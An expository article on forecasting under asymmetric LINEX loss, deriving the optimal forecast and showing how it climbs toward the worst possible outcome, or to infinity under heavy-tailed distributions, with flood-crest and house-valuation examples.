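# Optimal forecasts when the penalty for underprediction is extreme or unbounded

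## How does a forecaster choose one number when guessing too low costs more?

Forecasters often have to reduce what they know about an uncertain quantity, such as the crest of a flood or the sale price of a house, to one number. The best number depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad each possible error would be. If guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, the best forecast is higher than the number the forecaster expects. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem, called forecasting under asymmetric loss, since the late 1960s, and for some kinds of loss they can derive an exact formula for the best number. As the penalty for guessing too low grows without bound, the best number rises to the worst outcome the forecaster thinks possible, or to infinity, and readers can no longer use it to judge how likely any outcome is. A similar divergence appears in the economics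 of catastrophe and in the philosophy of decisions with enormous stakes, and it bears on precautionary arguments about artificial intelligence.

### From a distribution to a single number

Suppose a hydrologist is forecasting how high a river will crest next month. Her *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible crests, given what she knows now. A *point forecast* is a single number that she reports in place of that distribution. If Y is the outcome and f is the point forecast, the error is e = Y − f, which is positive when the forecast is too low. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each error. The *expected loss* of a forecast is its average penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the optimal point forecast is the f that minimizes it.

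The most familiar loss is squared error, e². Its expected value splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The variance does not depend on f, and the other part is zero only when f equals E[Y], so a forecaster penalized by squared error should report the mean. A forecaster penalized by absolute error, the size of the miss, should report the median.

People who ask for forecasts often leave the loss function unstated. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a well-informed forecaster can then score worse than one who gives the same number every day. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the prices reported the true mean each day, an "optimist" always answered 5 and a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against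 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On average absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. When Gneiting divided each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist did best. The statistician lost on the last two measures because the mean was not the best forecast under either. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the loss function in advance or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean.

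Squared error also gives the same penalty whether a river crests five feet above the forecast or five feet below it. That is hard to defend. Cressie (2022) points out in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* that a forecast that is too high may bring evacuation orders that later look like a needless nuisance, while one that is too low may lead to the loss of homes, livestock and lives.

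### LINEX loss

A standard way to put that asymmetry into a formula is LINEX loss:

L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1, with a above 0

The name joins "linear" and "exponential", after the two arms of the curve. At e = 0 the loss is zero, and it rises in both directions from there. When the forecast is much too low, exp(ae) swamps the other terms and the loss grows exponentially. When the forecast is much too high, exp(ae) shrinks towards nothing and leaves roughly a|e| − 1, close to a straight line. The parameter a, the penalty steepness, sets how fast the loss from underprediction grows. (Zellner and Cressie measure the error as forecast minus outcome, so the sign of a in their formulas is the reverse of the one used here.)

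An exponent has to be a pure number, so the units of a are one over the units of the outcome. For example, a steepness of 0.4 per foot is the same as about 1.31 per metre. It can be easier to think about 1/a, which is an error size. The loss from an underprediction of 1/a is about twice the loss from an overprediction of the same size. For errors much smaller than 1/a, the loss is nearly the same in both directions and close to a²e²/2, which is squared error times a constant.

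The economist Hal Varian introduced the function in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975) for valuing property for tax. In *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Cain and Janssen (1995) asked an estate agent what errors would cost and fitted the curve to the answers. Overvaluing a house was the worse mistake in that setting, and the fitted steepness a was 0.0000212 per dollar, which makes 1/a about $47,000. This agent's losses were therefore only mildly lopsided over ordinary errors, with a $10,000 overvaluation costing about 15 percent more than a $10,000 undervaluation. More recently, Cressie has proposed the function for forecasting the crest of a river after heavy rain, where an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate.

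### Deriving the best forecast

To find the optimal f, put e = Y − f into the loss and average over the predictive distribution. Because f is a fixed number, exp(a(Y − f)) separates into exp(−af) times exp(aY), and the factor exp(−af) comes outside the average:

E[L] = exp(−af) M(a) − a(E[Y] − f) − 1

Here M(a) = E[exp(aY)] is the *moment generating function* of Y, the average of exp(aY) over the predictive distribution. The name comes from its power series in a, whose coefficients contain the moments of Y (the mean of Y, the mean of Y² and so on). For some distributions M(a) is infinite and the derivation fails, so we assume for now that M(a) is finite.

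Raising f pulls the expected loss in two directions. It shrinks the exponential term, which carries the danger of guessing too low, and it adds to the linear cost of guessing too high. The best f is where the two effects balance at the margin. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

−a exp(−af) M(a) + a = 0

so exp(af) = M(a), and taking logarithms gives

f* = (1/a) ln M(a) = (1/a) ln E[exp(aY)]

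The second derivative, a² exp(−af) M(a), is positive for every f, so this is the only minimum. *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) gives the same formula with the sign of a reversed.

The balance condition can also be written in terms of the error e. Under LINEX loss, the best forecast makes exp(ae) average to one, whereas under squared error it makes e average to zero. A large underprediction (positive e) raises the average of exp(ae) steeply, but even a very large overprediction can't bring exp(ae) below zero, so the forecaster has to keep large underpredictions rare.

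The optimum never lies below the mean. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(aY) is at least exp(aE[Y]); taking logarithms and dividing by a gives f* ≥ E[Y]. The two are equal only if there is no uncertainty at all. For small a, the power series of the logarithm shows how large the gap is:

f* = E[Y] + a Var(Y)/2 + terms in a² and higher powers

As a goes to zero, the terms after E[Y] disappear and the forecast approaches the mean, because the loss approaches squared error.

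For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, M(a) = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). The higher terms vanish and the formula is exact for every a:

f* = μ + aσ²/2

The forecaster adds a safety margin to the mean, proportional to the steepness of the penalty and to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin. Cain and Janssen's agent adjusts downwards instead, because overvaluing a house costs more than undervaluing it. Their regression on 133 house sales has a residual standard deviation of $8,498, which gives an adjustment of about $765 on houses that sold for $110,000 on average.

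### A flood crest in numbers

In the spring of 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The spring outlook for East Grand Forks was 49 feet, but the river crested at 54.35, according to *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the National Weather Service's survey of the disaster. The agency put the damage in the immediate area at $3.6 billion. Chicago magazine, drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, reports that the levees could withstand a crest of 51 feet and that a miss of about five feet was normal for outlooks issued two months ahead. Silver's own article, as quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), puts the levees at 52 feet and the chance that the river would top them at about 35 percent.

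Suppose the predictive distribution for the crest is normal, with mean 49 feet and standard deviation 5 feet. The chance of a crest above 51 feet is then 34 percent, near Silver's figure. Using 49 feet as the mean is a simplification, because it came from a model run that assumed a normal spring warm-up and average precipitation, and nobody offered it as the mean of a distribution.

Now let a be 0.4 per foot, at which a forecast five feet too low costs about four times as much as one five feet too high. Then

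ln M(0.4) = 0.4 × 49 + 0.16 × 25/2 = 19.6 + 2 = 21.6

and f* = 21.6/0.4 = 54 feet. That this lands so close to the actual crest is luck, since nothing in the calculation knew about the crest. With no better information than before, the forecaster now reports a figure five feet above her mean. The gain in expected loss is large. Reporting the mean has an expected loss of exp(a²σ²/2) − 1, about 6.4 here, and reporting 54 feet brings it down to a²σ²/2, which is 2.

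Other values of a give other forecasts from the same beliefs:

| Steepness a (per foot) | Cost of 5 feet too low, relative to 5 feet too high | Optimal forecast f* (feet) | Chance that the crest exceeds f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 50.25 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 54.0 | 16% |
| 0.752 | 13.7 | 58.4 | 3% |

The steepness a in the bottom row comes from a method of Cressie's. After the 2022 Australian floods, the head of the country's insurance council said that about 3 percent of spending on such disasters goes to prevention and 97 percent to cleanup. Cressie takes this as a reason to forecast the level that the river has a 97 percent chance of staying below. For a normal distribution, that level is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, so he sets aσ/2 = 1.88, which gives a = 3.76/σ.

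He offers this as a loose, back-of-the-envelope calculation. A split of spending is not the same as the relative cost of one more foot of error in either direction. The recipe also ties a to the forecaster's uncertainty, though a is supposed to describe only costs. A hydrologist who became twice as unsure would have to halve her a, as if floods had become less harmful. A forecaster still needs some such judgement, because the river data don't include the value of a flooded house.

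### Why a biased forecast can be rational

A forecaster who follows the formula deliberately forecasts too high on average. In the example, her mean error is −5 feet, year after year. Many economists had treated a lasting bias like that as evidence of irrationality, but Zellner disputed this in a 1986 note. He showed that under LINEX loss, in a standard regression problem, the usual unbiased prediction is *inadmissible*, because the biased one has a lower expected loss whatever the true values of the unknown coefficients. The forecaster's bias is rational here because it minimises her expected loss.

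Zellner pointed to a survey of American macroeconomic forecasts in which nearly all the forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated real growth. This could be a quirk of the period, irrationality, or rational shading by forecasters for whom overestimating inflation would have been the worse mistake. He conceded that one cannot distinguish these explanations from past errors alone. If one assumes LINEX loss and normal errors, one can infer the steepness from the bias as minus twice the mean error divided by the variance. For the river, this gives 10/25, or 0.4 per foot, which is the correct value. But the estimate depends on those assumptions, and Zellner called for research into forecasters' actual losses.

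The optimal bias also changes over time. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, stress that it depends on the variance at the time of the forecast, so a fixed margin can do worse than no margin. Suppose the hydrologist always adds 5 feet to her mean forecast, but in a quiet year her standard deviation is only 2 feet. At a = 0.4, the optimal margin that year is 0.8 feet, with an expected loss of 0.32. The expected loss is 0.38 if she reports the mean and 1.19 if she adds her usual 5 feet.

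The forecast f*, here 54 feet, is a number to act on, or to report to someone who will act on it, while the expected crest is still 49 feet. A town deciding how high to pile sandbags can use 54, provided that a = 0.4 reflects the town's losses from forecast errors. A resident who reads 54 as the most likely crest will be misled by five feet, and an engineer who takes it for a neutral estimate and adds a safety margin will allow for underprediction twice. The town could not have calculated either number from the outlook it had in 1997, which gave two scenarios, one with no further precipitation and one with the normal amount, but no probabilities. The National Weather Service survey recommended issuing crest levels at several probabilities of exceedance, so that users could decide how much risk to accept.

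## What happens to the forecast as the penalty grows?

In the flood example, raising the steepness a moved the best forecast up by several feet, although the hydrologist's beliefs about the river stayed the same. If a keeps growing, the forecast keeps rising, and its limit depends only on the highest crest to which she gives any chance.

### The limit and its proof

The *upper limit* of an outcome Y, which mathematicians call the essential supremum, is the smallest value that Y exceeds with probability zero. For the roll of a die, it is 6. For a normal distribution, it is infinite, because there is some probability of exceeding any given number. Outcomes with probability zero don't affect the upper limit, but it is never below an outcome with positive probability, even one in a trillion. In finance, it is one of the spectral risk measures, which average the possible costs of a position and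 give more weight to the worse ones. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) treats it as the "most risk-averse" of these measures.

Write u for the upper limit, and suppose first that it is finite. Y exceeds u with probability zero, so the average of exp(aY) can't be larger than exp(au). Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives

f* ≤ u

Now pick any number c below u. Y exceeds c with some positive probability, and whenever it does, exp(aY) is larger than exp(ac). The other outcomes can only add to the average, because an exponential is never negative. So M(a) is at least exp(ac) P(Y > c), and

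f* ≥ c + (1/a) ln P(Y > c)

The logarithm is negative but stays fixed as a grows, so dividing it by a shrinks it towards zero. The forecast therefore eventually exceeds any given value below c, and c can be as close to u as we like. Since f* can't exceed u, it must tend to u. When u is infinite, the lower bound alone shows that f* eventually exceeds every finite number.

The probability drops out in the limit because it only multiplies the exponential from outside, while the steepness, a, multiplies the outcome inside the exponent. After taking logarithms, the probability is a constant added to a term that grows in proportion to a. For a fair die, the best forecast is 4.66 at a = 1, 5.82 at a = 10 and 5.98 at a = 100. For a loaded die that shows a six once in a million throws, the forecast also approaches 6, but more slowly.

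An optimal forecast is *degenerate* if it equals the outcome's upper limit, or is infinite, regardless of the probabilities below that limit. If the outcome is uncertain and has a finite upper limit u, the optimal forecast f* is below u for any finite a and becomes degenerate only as a approaches infinity.

The forecast also never turns back on the way up. Gerber, in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, studied the same formula as a rule for pricing insurance, with Y as the claims, f* as the premium and a as the insurer's aversion to risk. He proved that the premium rises strictly with a unless the claims are certain. To see why, write K(a) for ln M(a), so that f* = K(a)/a. Differentiating gives

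a² × (slope of f*) = aK′(a) − K(a)

The right-hand side is zero at a = 0, and its derivative is aK″(a). K″(a) is the variance Y would have if the forecaster multiplied the probability of each outcome y by exp(ay)/M(a), which shifts probability toward higher outcomes. This variance is positive unless Y is certain, so the right-hand side and the slope are both positive for every a above zero.

The mean of the reweighted distribution is K′(a), which actuaries call the Esscher premium. *Limit Behavior of the Expected Esscher Transform* (Drozdenko, 2016) shows that this mean also tends to the upper limit from below. It approaches the limit faster than f* does, because f* is the average of K′ over all steepnesses from 0 to a, including small ones where K′ is near the ordinary mean.

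### Where losing the probabilities is useful

The limit theorem is also useful in computer science, for games in which several players move around a network and chance decides some of the moves. In *Finding equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) prove it by the same two bounds, with the signs reversed, for a player who values a gamble by this formula. One example is a lottery ticket that pays $40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing, for a mean payoff of $1. In the notation used here, the formula gives the ticket a value of $8.50 when a is 0.1 per dollar and $36.31 when a is 1 per dollar. In the limit, the ticket is worth $40 to what they call an extreme optimist, even if the odds of winning are one in a billion.

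For Brice and colleagues this is an advantage. An extreme optimist is a reasonable model of a hacker who can keep trying until an attack works, and the analyst can use the model without knowing any of the probabilities. An algorithm can also decide whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range if every player is an extreme optimist or an extreme pessimist, which no algorithm can do in general if the players weigh the probabilities by the original formula. But their extreme player only has to choose a move, while a forecaster usually has readers who want to know how likely something is.

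### A yes-or-no event

The simplest outcome to follow all the way to the limit is an event that either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). If p is the probability that it happens, then M(a) = 1 − p + p exp(a), and

f* = (1/a) ln(1 − p + p exp(a))

For small a this is close to p, the ordinary mean. Once p exp(a) is much larger than one, the 1 − p hardly matters and

f* ≈ 1 − ln(1/p)/a

The forecast falls short of 1 by ln(1/p)/a. This shortfall is larger for rarer events, but a steeper penalty shrinks it for every p.

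| Probability of the event | f* at a = 10 | f* at a = 100 | f* at a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.314 | 0.931 | 0.9931 |
| 1% | 0.540 | 0.954 | 0.9954 |
| 50% | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.9993 |

At a = 10, the forecast is 0.314 for a one-in-a-thousand event and 0.931 for a coin toss. At a = 1,000, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.01, so a reader who sees rounded figures can't tell them apart.

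The steepness values in the table are more extreme than they look, because a appears in an exponent. At a = 10, the penalty for forecasting 0 when the event happens is about 2,400 times the penalty for forecasting 1 when it doesn't. At a = 100, the ratio is about 10^41. No insurer or flood agency could estimate a ratio like that from its records. It could only come from an argument, for instance that one of the two errors must be avoided no matter what.

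Well before that point, though, the forecast is far above the event's probability. It passes 0.5 when a equals 2 ln((1 − p)/p), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-thousand event, 27.6 for one in a million and 41.4 for one in a billion. Making the event a million times rarer therefore only triples the steepness needed. The penalty for missing the event has to rise much faster, roughly with the square of the odds against it. For the one-in-a-thousand event, the penalty for a complete miss has to be about 78,000 times that for a complete false alarm before the best forecast reaches 0.5.

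A forecaster could also leave out probabilities by using the minimax rule, which picks the forecast whose largest possible loss is smallest. Cressie rejects this rule because it is "blind to the uncertainty" in the outcome. Under LINEX loss, the minimax forecast of a yes-or-no event is the value that gives the same loss whether or not the event happens. This value is close to 1 − ln(a)/a, or 0.770 at a = 10, 0.954 at a = 100 and 0.993 at a = 1,000. The forecast that minimizes expected loss does depend on p for every value of a, but as a grows it approaches 1, just as the minimax forecast does without using p.

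### Totals of many independent events

At a fixed steepness, the best forecast of a total of independent outcomes is the sum of their separate best forecasts. The safety margins therefore add up too, without the reduction forecasters often expect from errors cancelling. This happens because the moment generating function of the sum is the product of the separate ones, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Gerber showed that among premiums derived from an insurer's utility function, only this exponential rule and the plain mean add up in this way.

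If a hundred independent events each have a probability of 1 percent, the expected number that happen is 1. At a = 10 per event, the best forecast of the number is 100 × 0.540, or 54, and the chance that 54 or more of them happen is less than 1 in 10^79. As a grows further, the forecast approaches 100, the number if every event happens. A forecaster predicting the total would probably choose a smaller steepness, since an error of one event out of a hundred is minor. At a = 0.1 per event, the best forecast is 1.05. A steepness that looks tolerable for one event can therefore be absurd for the total, and anyone who uses the same a for both has to check what it implies for the larger errors.

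### The same forecast as a worst case

The forecast can also be written as the answer to a different problem. Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, express the same quantity as a search over alternative probability distributions. Write P for the forecaster's own distribution and Q for an alternative. In the notation used here,

f* = the largest value, over all Q, of (mean of Y under Q) − (1/a) H(Q|P)

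H(Q|P) is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far Q departs from P. It is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out.

On this reading, the forecaster looks for the distribution Q with the highest mean after subtracting a weighted relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from her belief P. The weight falls as the steepness a grows. When a is small, the weight is large, so she stays near P and reports something near her own mean. As a grows, she can choose a Q that puts nearly all its probability near the upper limit. She still can't go past the limit, because the relative entropy is infinite there, whatever its weight.

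For the yes-or-no event, suppose Q makes the event certain. The mean under Q is then 1 and the relative entropy is ln(1/p), which gives the approximation used above, 1 − ln(1/p)/a. The term ln(1/p)/a is the amount subtracted for treating the event as certain. With p = 1 percent and a = 10, the event has probability 99.6 percent under the best Q, and subtracting the relative entropy divided by a gives a forecast of 0.540.

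### Outcomes with no upper limit

If there is no worst outcome, the forecast rises without limit as the penalty grows steeper. For a normal distribution, the optimal forecast is f* = μ + aσ²/2, which rises linearly with the steepness a at a rate set by the variance. Once a is large enough, the spread of the distribution affects the forecast more than its mean does.

One river's crest has a mean of 10 feet above the usual level and a standard deviation of 1 foot. Another's has a mean of 2 feet and a standard deviation of 3 feet. The best forecasts are 10 + 0.5a and 2 + 4.5a. At a = 1 per foot, they are 10.5 and 6.5 feet, in the order most people would expect. They tie at 11 feet when a = 2, and the second river's forecast is higher for any larger a. At a = 4, the forecasts are 12 and 20 feet. Anyone ranking the rivers by these forecasts would send sandbags to the second, even though it rises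 higher than the first less than 1 percent of the time if the two crests are independent.

In the Red River example, a steepness of 5 per foot would put the forecast at 111.5 feet, or 12.5 standard deviations above the mean. No flood record is long enough to test whether crests follow a normal distribution that far out, and crests in a real river valley have some physical limit, while the normal distribution has none. At high steepness, the forecast depends on the part of the distribution where the forecaster has the least evidence.

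Gerber gives an example of the normal formula failing for an outcome with an upper limit. Suppose the claims are either 0 or 10, with equal probability, so the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. With a = 0.6, the normal formula sets the premium at the mean plus 0.3 times the variance. That comes to 12.5, which is more than the insurer could ever have to pay. The exact formula gives 8.85.

The variance can also understate the climb. Gerber's proof uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as the number of claims in a year. For a Poisson count with mean m,

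f* = m(exp(a) − 1)/a

The Poisson forecast is finite for every a, but it grows almost exponentially with a. When m = 1, the mean and variance are both 1. At a = 10, the normal formula would then give a forecast of 6, while the Poisson forecast is about 2,203.

An exponential distribution behaves differently again. With rate 1 it has a mean of 1, and the chance that Y exceeds y is exp(−y). To find M(a), multiply exp(ay) by the density exp(−y) and integrate over y from zero upwards. The result is 1/(1 − a) as long as a is below 1, so

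f* = −ln(1 − a)/a

This gives 1.39 at a = 0.5 and 4.65 at a = 0.99. When a is 1 or more, the integral is infinite because exp(ay) grows at least as fast as the density shrinks. Every finite forecast then has an infinite expected loss, and the formula gives an infinite f*. It is hard to tell from the forecast that a is close to this limit, because even at a = 0.99 the forecast is an ordinary-looking number that the outcome exceeds about 1 percent of the time.

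Gerber calls a risk uninsurable when its premium is infinite. He found that this can happen when an insurer doesn't know the true claim rate. Suppose that claims of one unit each follow a Poisson distribution, and the insurer describes the unknown rate θ by a gamma distribution, whose upper tail shrinks roughly like exp(−cθ). The premium is finite only if exp(a) − 1 is less than c. After t years of records, c becomes c + t, however many claims came in. If c starts at 1, an insurer with steepness a = 2 can't offer a finite premium at first, but can after about five and a half years. Many claims in those years would raise the premium but wouldn't make it infinite, because each year of data makes the upper tail of the gamma distribution shrink faster.

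### Four kinds of upper tail

What happens to f* as a grows therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities of high outcomes fall away.

| Upper tail of the predictive distribution | Examples | Best forecast as a grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a finite upper limit | Yes-or-no event, roll of a die | Rises to the upper limit |
| No upper limit, M(a) finite for every a | Normal, Poisson | Finite at each a, but grows without bound |
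| M(a) finite only up to some threshold | Exponential, Poisson with an uncertain (gamma) rate | Finite below the threshold, infinite above it |
| M(a) infinite for every positive a | Lognormal, Pareto | Infinite at any positive a |

Föllmer and Knispel's results assume that exp(a|Y|) has a finite average for every positive a, which excludes the distributions in the last two rows. Distributions in the last row have a *heavy upper tail*, and their forecast is infinite even without an extreme penalty. In the third row, the threshold depends on the units and scale of the outcome. For an exponential distribution, the threshold is one over the mean, so an outcome with a mean of 5 feet has an infinite forecast once a reaches 0.2 per foot. The same steepness added only 2.5 feet to the normal forecast for the Red River.

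## Why can the best forecast be infinite under a moderate penalty?

A heavy upper tail makes the best forecast infinite even for a forecaster who minds underprediction only slightly more than overprediction. The Pareto, lognormal and Student t distributions all have such a tail, and being unsure of the variance is enough to give her a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Exponential growth against a slow decline

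M(a) is finite only if the density of Y falls fast enough to offset the growth of exp(ay). Under a Pareto distribution, a common model for large insurance claims, the chance of exceeding y is proportional to y^(−k) for some positive k, and the density is proportional to y^(−k−1). The power series of the exponential shows that exp(ay) is larger than (ay)^n/n! for every whole number n and positive y. For any n larger than k + 1, this bound times the density grows without limit as y increases, so exp(ay) times the density eventually does too, and M(a) is infinite. This happens for every positive a, although the growth starts at a larger y when a is smaller.

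The Student t distribution looks like a normal distribution with fatter tails. Far from the centre, its density falls like y^(−ν−1), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, so the Pareto argument applies again. The distribution approaches the normal as ν grows, but M(a) stays infinite for every finite ν. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, note that this moment generating function exists only at zero.

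The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, has a tail that falls faster than any power of y, and the averages of Y, Y², Y³ and so on are all finite. But its density contains exp(−(ln y − m)²/2v), where m and v are the mean and variance of the logarithm. The square of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than ay, so the density falls more slowly than exp(ay) grows. Academic actuaries often call a tail heavy when the moment generating function doesn't exist. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the lognormal as a case where that test disagrees with one based on moments.

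The best forecast can be infinite even when the penalty is mild. Take a lognormal outcome with a median of 1 and v = 1, which has a standard deviation of about 2.16, and let a be 0.1. An underprediction of one standard deviation is penalized only about 15 percent more than an overprediction of the same size. Even so, the product of exp(ay) and the density stops falling at y = 49, a value the outcome exceeds about once in 20,000 times, and keeps rising from there.

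### All finite forecasts tie

When M(a) is infinite, every finite forecast has infinite expected loss. If a hydrologist's predictive distribution were this heavy-tailed, forecasting a crest of 49 feet, 54 feet or one mile would carry the same infinite expected loss.

She could try to break the tie by averaging the difference between two losses. If f is the higher forecast and g the lower, the loss from f minus the loss from g is

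[exp(−af) − exp(−ag)] exp(aY) + a(f − g)

The bracket is negative, so the average difference is minus infinity and the higher forecast is better. This holds for any pair of forecasts, so f* is infinite in the sense that a higher forecast is always better and no finite number minimizes the expected loss.

It is doubtful whether she should minimize expected loss at all here. The usual justification for doing so comes from the axioms of expected utility theory. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with those axioms, so one has to exclude such gambles or bound the utility function.

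Even when a forecast's mean loss is infinite, its loss still has a median and other quantiles. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) advises against discarding the models with smaller medians when every model being compared has an infinite mean loss. But a forecaster who ranks by the median has changed her objective, because the median does not reflect how large the losses above it are.

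It is also hard to tell from past scores which forecaster is better. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) considers the milder case in which the differences between two forecasters' losses have a finite mean but infinite variance. The standard test statistic then does not approach a normal distribution, so its usual critical values may be misleading.

### Not knowing the variance

Suppose that Y is normal with a known mean μ and an unknown variance. It is convenient to work with the precision w, which is one over the variance. The usual belief about w is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to

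w^(ν/2 − 1) exp(−νs²w/2)

where s is a typical size for the errors and ν measures how much information lies behind it. Given w, the density of Y is proportional to w^(1/2) exp(−w(y − μ)²/2). Multiplying the two and integrating over w leaves

[1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

up to a constant. This is the Student t density with ν degrees of freedom, centred on μ with scale s. Textbooks set the calculation as an exercise, and *Bayesian Core* (2009) works through a version of it. Each normal distribution in the mixture has a light tail, but the mixture includes normals with enormous variances, and far enough out they supply nearly all the probability.

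In the flood example, the standard deviation of 5 feet was taken as known. If the hydrologist instead estimated it from ten past forecast errors and has no other information about the variance, her predictive distribution is a Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, centred on 49 feet with a scale of 5 feet. The change would hardly matter in ordinary use, since the chance of a crest above 54 feet rises only from 16 to 17 percent, but it moves her optimal forecast at a = 0.4 from 54 feet to infinity.

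More data would not make an infinite forecast finite when the variance V of normal observations is unknown. Given V, the average of exp(aY) is exp(aμ + a²V/2), so M(a) is finite only if the probability density of V falls exponentially, and fast enough to offset exp(a²V/2). Each observation multiplies the density at very large V by about V^(−1/2), which adds only a power-law decline. In Gerber's insurance example, by contrast, each year of records made the upper tail fall faster, until the premium became finite.

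Fabrizi and Trivisano (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayes Analysis of the Log-normal Distribution Under Quadratic Loss Function*, work out how fast the prior belief about V must fall for the forecast to be finite. They estimate the mean of a lognormal quantity, which is M(1) for its logarithm. Applied to the problem here, with n past observations and an unknown mean, their condition is that the prior falls like exp(−cV) with c above a²(1 + 1/n)/2. The popular inverse-gamma prior, which is the gamma belief about w restated for V, doesn't satisfy this condition. Even unlimited data would only lower the required c to a²/2, so a finite forecast depends on a prior assumption about variances far larger than any in the data.

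Retail forecasters can also meet this infinity without choosing LINEX loss. They often model the logarithm of spending and then want the mean in dollars. In *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), the predictive distribution of log spending is a Student t, so mean spending in dollars is infinite. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, says that such distributions arise routinely in many kinds of linear models.

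In his 1986 note, Zellner avoided the difficulty by deriving the normal formula for a given variance and then letting the forecaster substitute an estimate. The expected loss of that forecast is finite for any one true variance. It becomes infinite only when the forecaster averages over every variance she can't rule out. If the hydrologist uses an estimate, her forecast stays at 54 feet, but she is treating 5 feet as if it were exact.

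### Simulations always return a finite number

Statisticians often compute the LINEX forecast by drawing many values from the predictive distribution, averaging their exponentials and taking the logarithm. An average of finitely many numbers is finite, so this method gives a finite answer even when M(a) does not exist. West makes the same point about sample averages from the distributions he discusses.

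If the hydrologist with ten past errors computes her forecast by simulation, the result depends on how many draws she simulates. It would usually be in the high fifties of feet with 10,000 draws and in the mid or high sixties with a million. A larger sample usually includes values further into the tail, and one or two extreme draws make up much of the average.

For example, in *Bayesian Estimators of the Location Parameter of the Normal Distribution*, van Niekerk and Bekker estimate a normal mean under LINEX loss when the variance is unknown. Their formula requires the moment generating function of a Student t distribution, which they describe as unknown and approximate by simulation, although it is infinite. They report that the resulting estimator has smaller squared errors than the sample mean. Even if it does, that can't show that the estimator is optimal under LINEX loss.

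*Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (Dixit, Holan and Wikle, 2024) computes LINEX forecasts of home values in New Jersey's 21 counties from simulated draws, but does not discuss whether the underlying average is finite. It may be finite, but the simulation could not have shown whether it is.

### House prices of minus $6.7 million

Cain and Janssen apply their method to a 20-year-old house with 115 square metres of floor space. The predictive mean is $111,195 and the standard deviation is $8,354. They state that the exact predictive distribution is a Student t with 141 degrees of freedom, of which 133 come from the house sales in their sample and 8 from the estate agent's prior judgement. Because 141 is large, they treat the distribution as normal. With a = 0.0000212 per dollar, the adjustment aσ²/2 is $740, so they lower the forecast to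 $110,455.

For this agent, overprediction carries the exponential penalty, so the optimal valuation depends on the average of exp(−aY), and whether that average is finite depends on the lower tail of the price. The Student t is symmetric, so its lower tail is as heavy as its upper one. The average is therefore infinite, and the optimal valuation of the house under the exact distribution is minus infinity. Cain and Janssen don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their loss function and predictive distribution.

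Their diagnostic checks could not have revealed it. The regression errors had a kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, of 3.01. A normal distribution has 3 and a Student t with 141 degrees of freedom has 3.04, and 133 sales are too few to distinguish the two. In any case, the t distribution comes from uncertainty about the variance, so it would apply even if the errors were exactly normal.

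Still, $740 is the right adjustment for any practical purpose. Let x be the distance below the mean, in units of the t distribution's scale, which is $8,294. The product of the exponential penalty and the density is then proportional to

exp(0.176x) (1 + x²/141)^(−71)

This peaks close to the mean and then falls to less than 10^−198 of its peak. It starts to rise again at x ≈ 807, about $6.7 million below the mean, and doesn't regain its earlier height until about $40 million below. The rise therefore begins at a price of about −$6.6 million, which is impossible for a house. A price of zero is only 13.4 scale units below the mean, and negative prices have a probability of less than one in 10^26 under the model.

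Ruling out negative prices makes the optimal adjustment under the t distribution finite and puts it within ten cents of the normal formula's. Allowing prices down to minus $30 million would give the same adjustment to the cent. The infinite adjustment comes entirely from impossible prices, and the normal approximation was a sensible way to discard them. The adjustment matters little here, since by Cain and Janssen's calculation, reporting the unadjusted mean raises an agent's expected loss by only about 1 percent.

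### When the far tail is the point

The hydrologist's infinite forecast is harder to dismiss. With 10 degrees of freedom and a = 0.4 per foot, the product of the penalty and the density rises all the way from the lowest crests to the highest, so no middle range determines the forecast before the tail dominates.

A river valley does have some physical limit on crest height, and any limit makes the forecast finite. But the forecast then depends on the limit she chooses. If she rules out crests above 70 feet, the best forecast is 55.6 feet. With a limit of 100 feet it is 64.5, and with a limit of 150 feet it is 95.4. Her distribution gives crests above 100 feet a probability of less than one in a million, yet moving the limit from 100 to 150 feet raises the forecast by 31 feet. Ten past errors give her no evidence about which limit is right.

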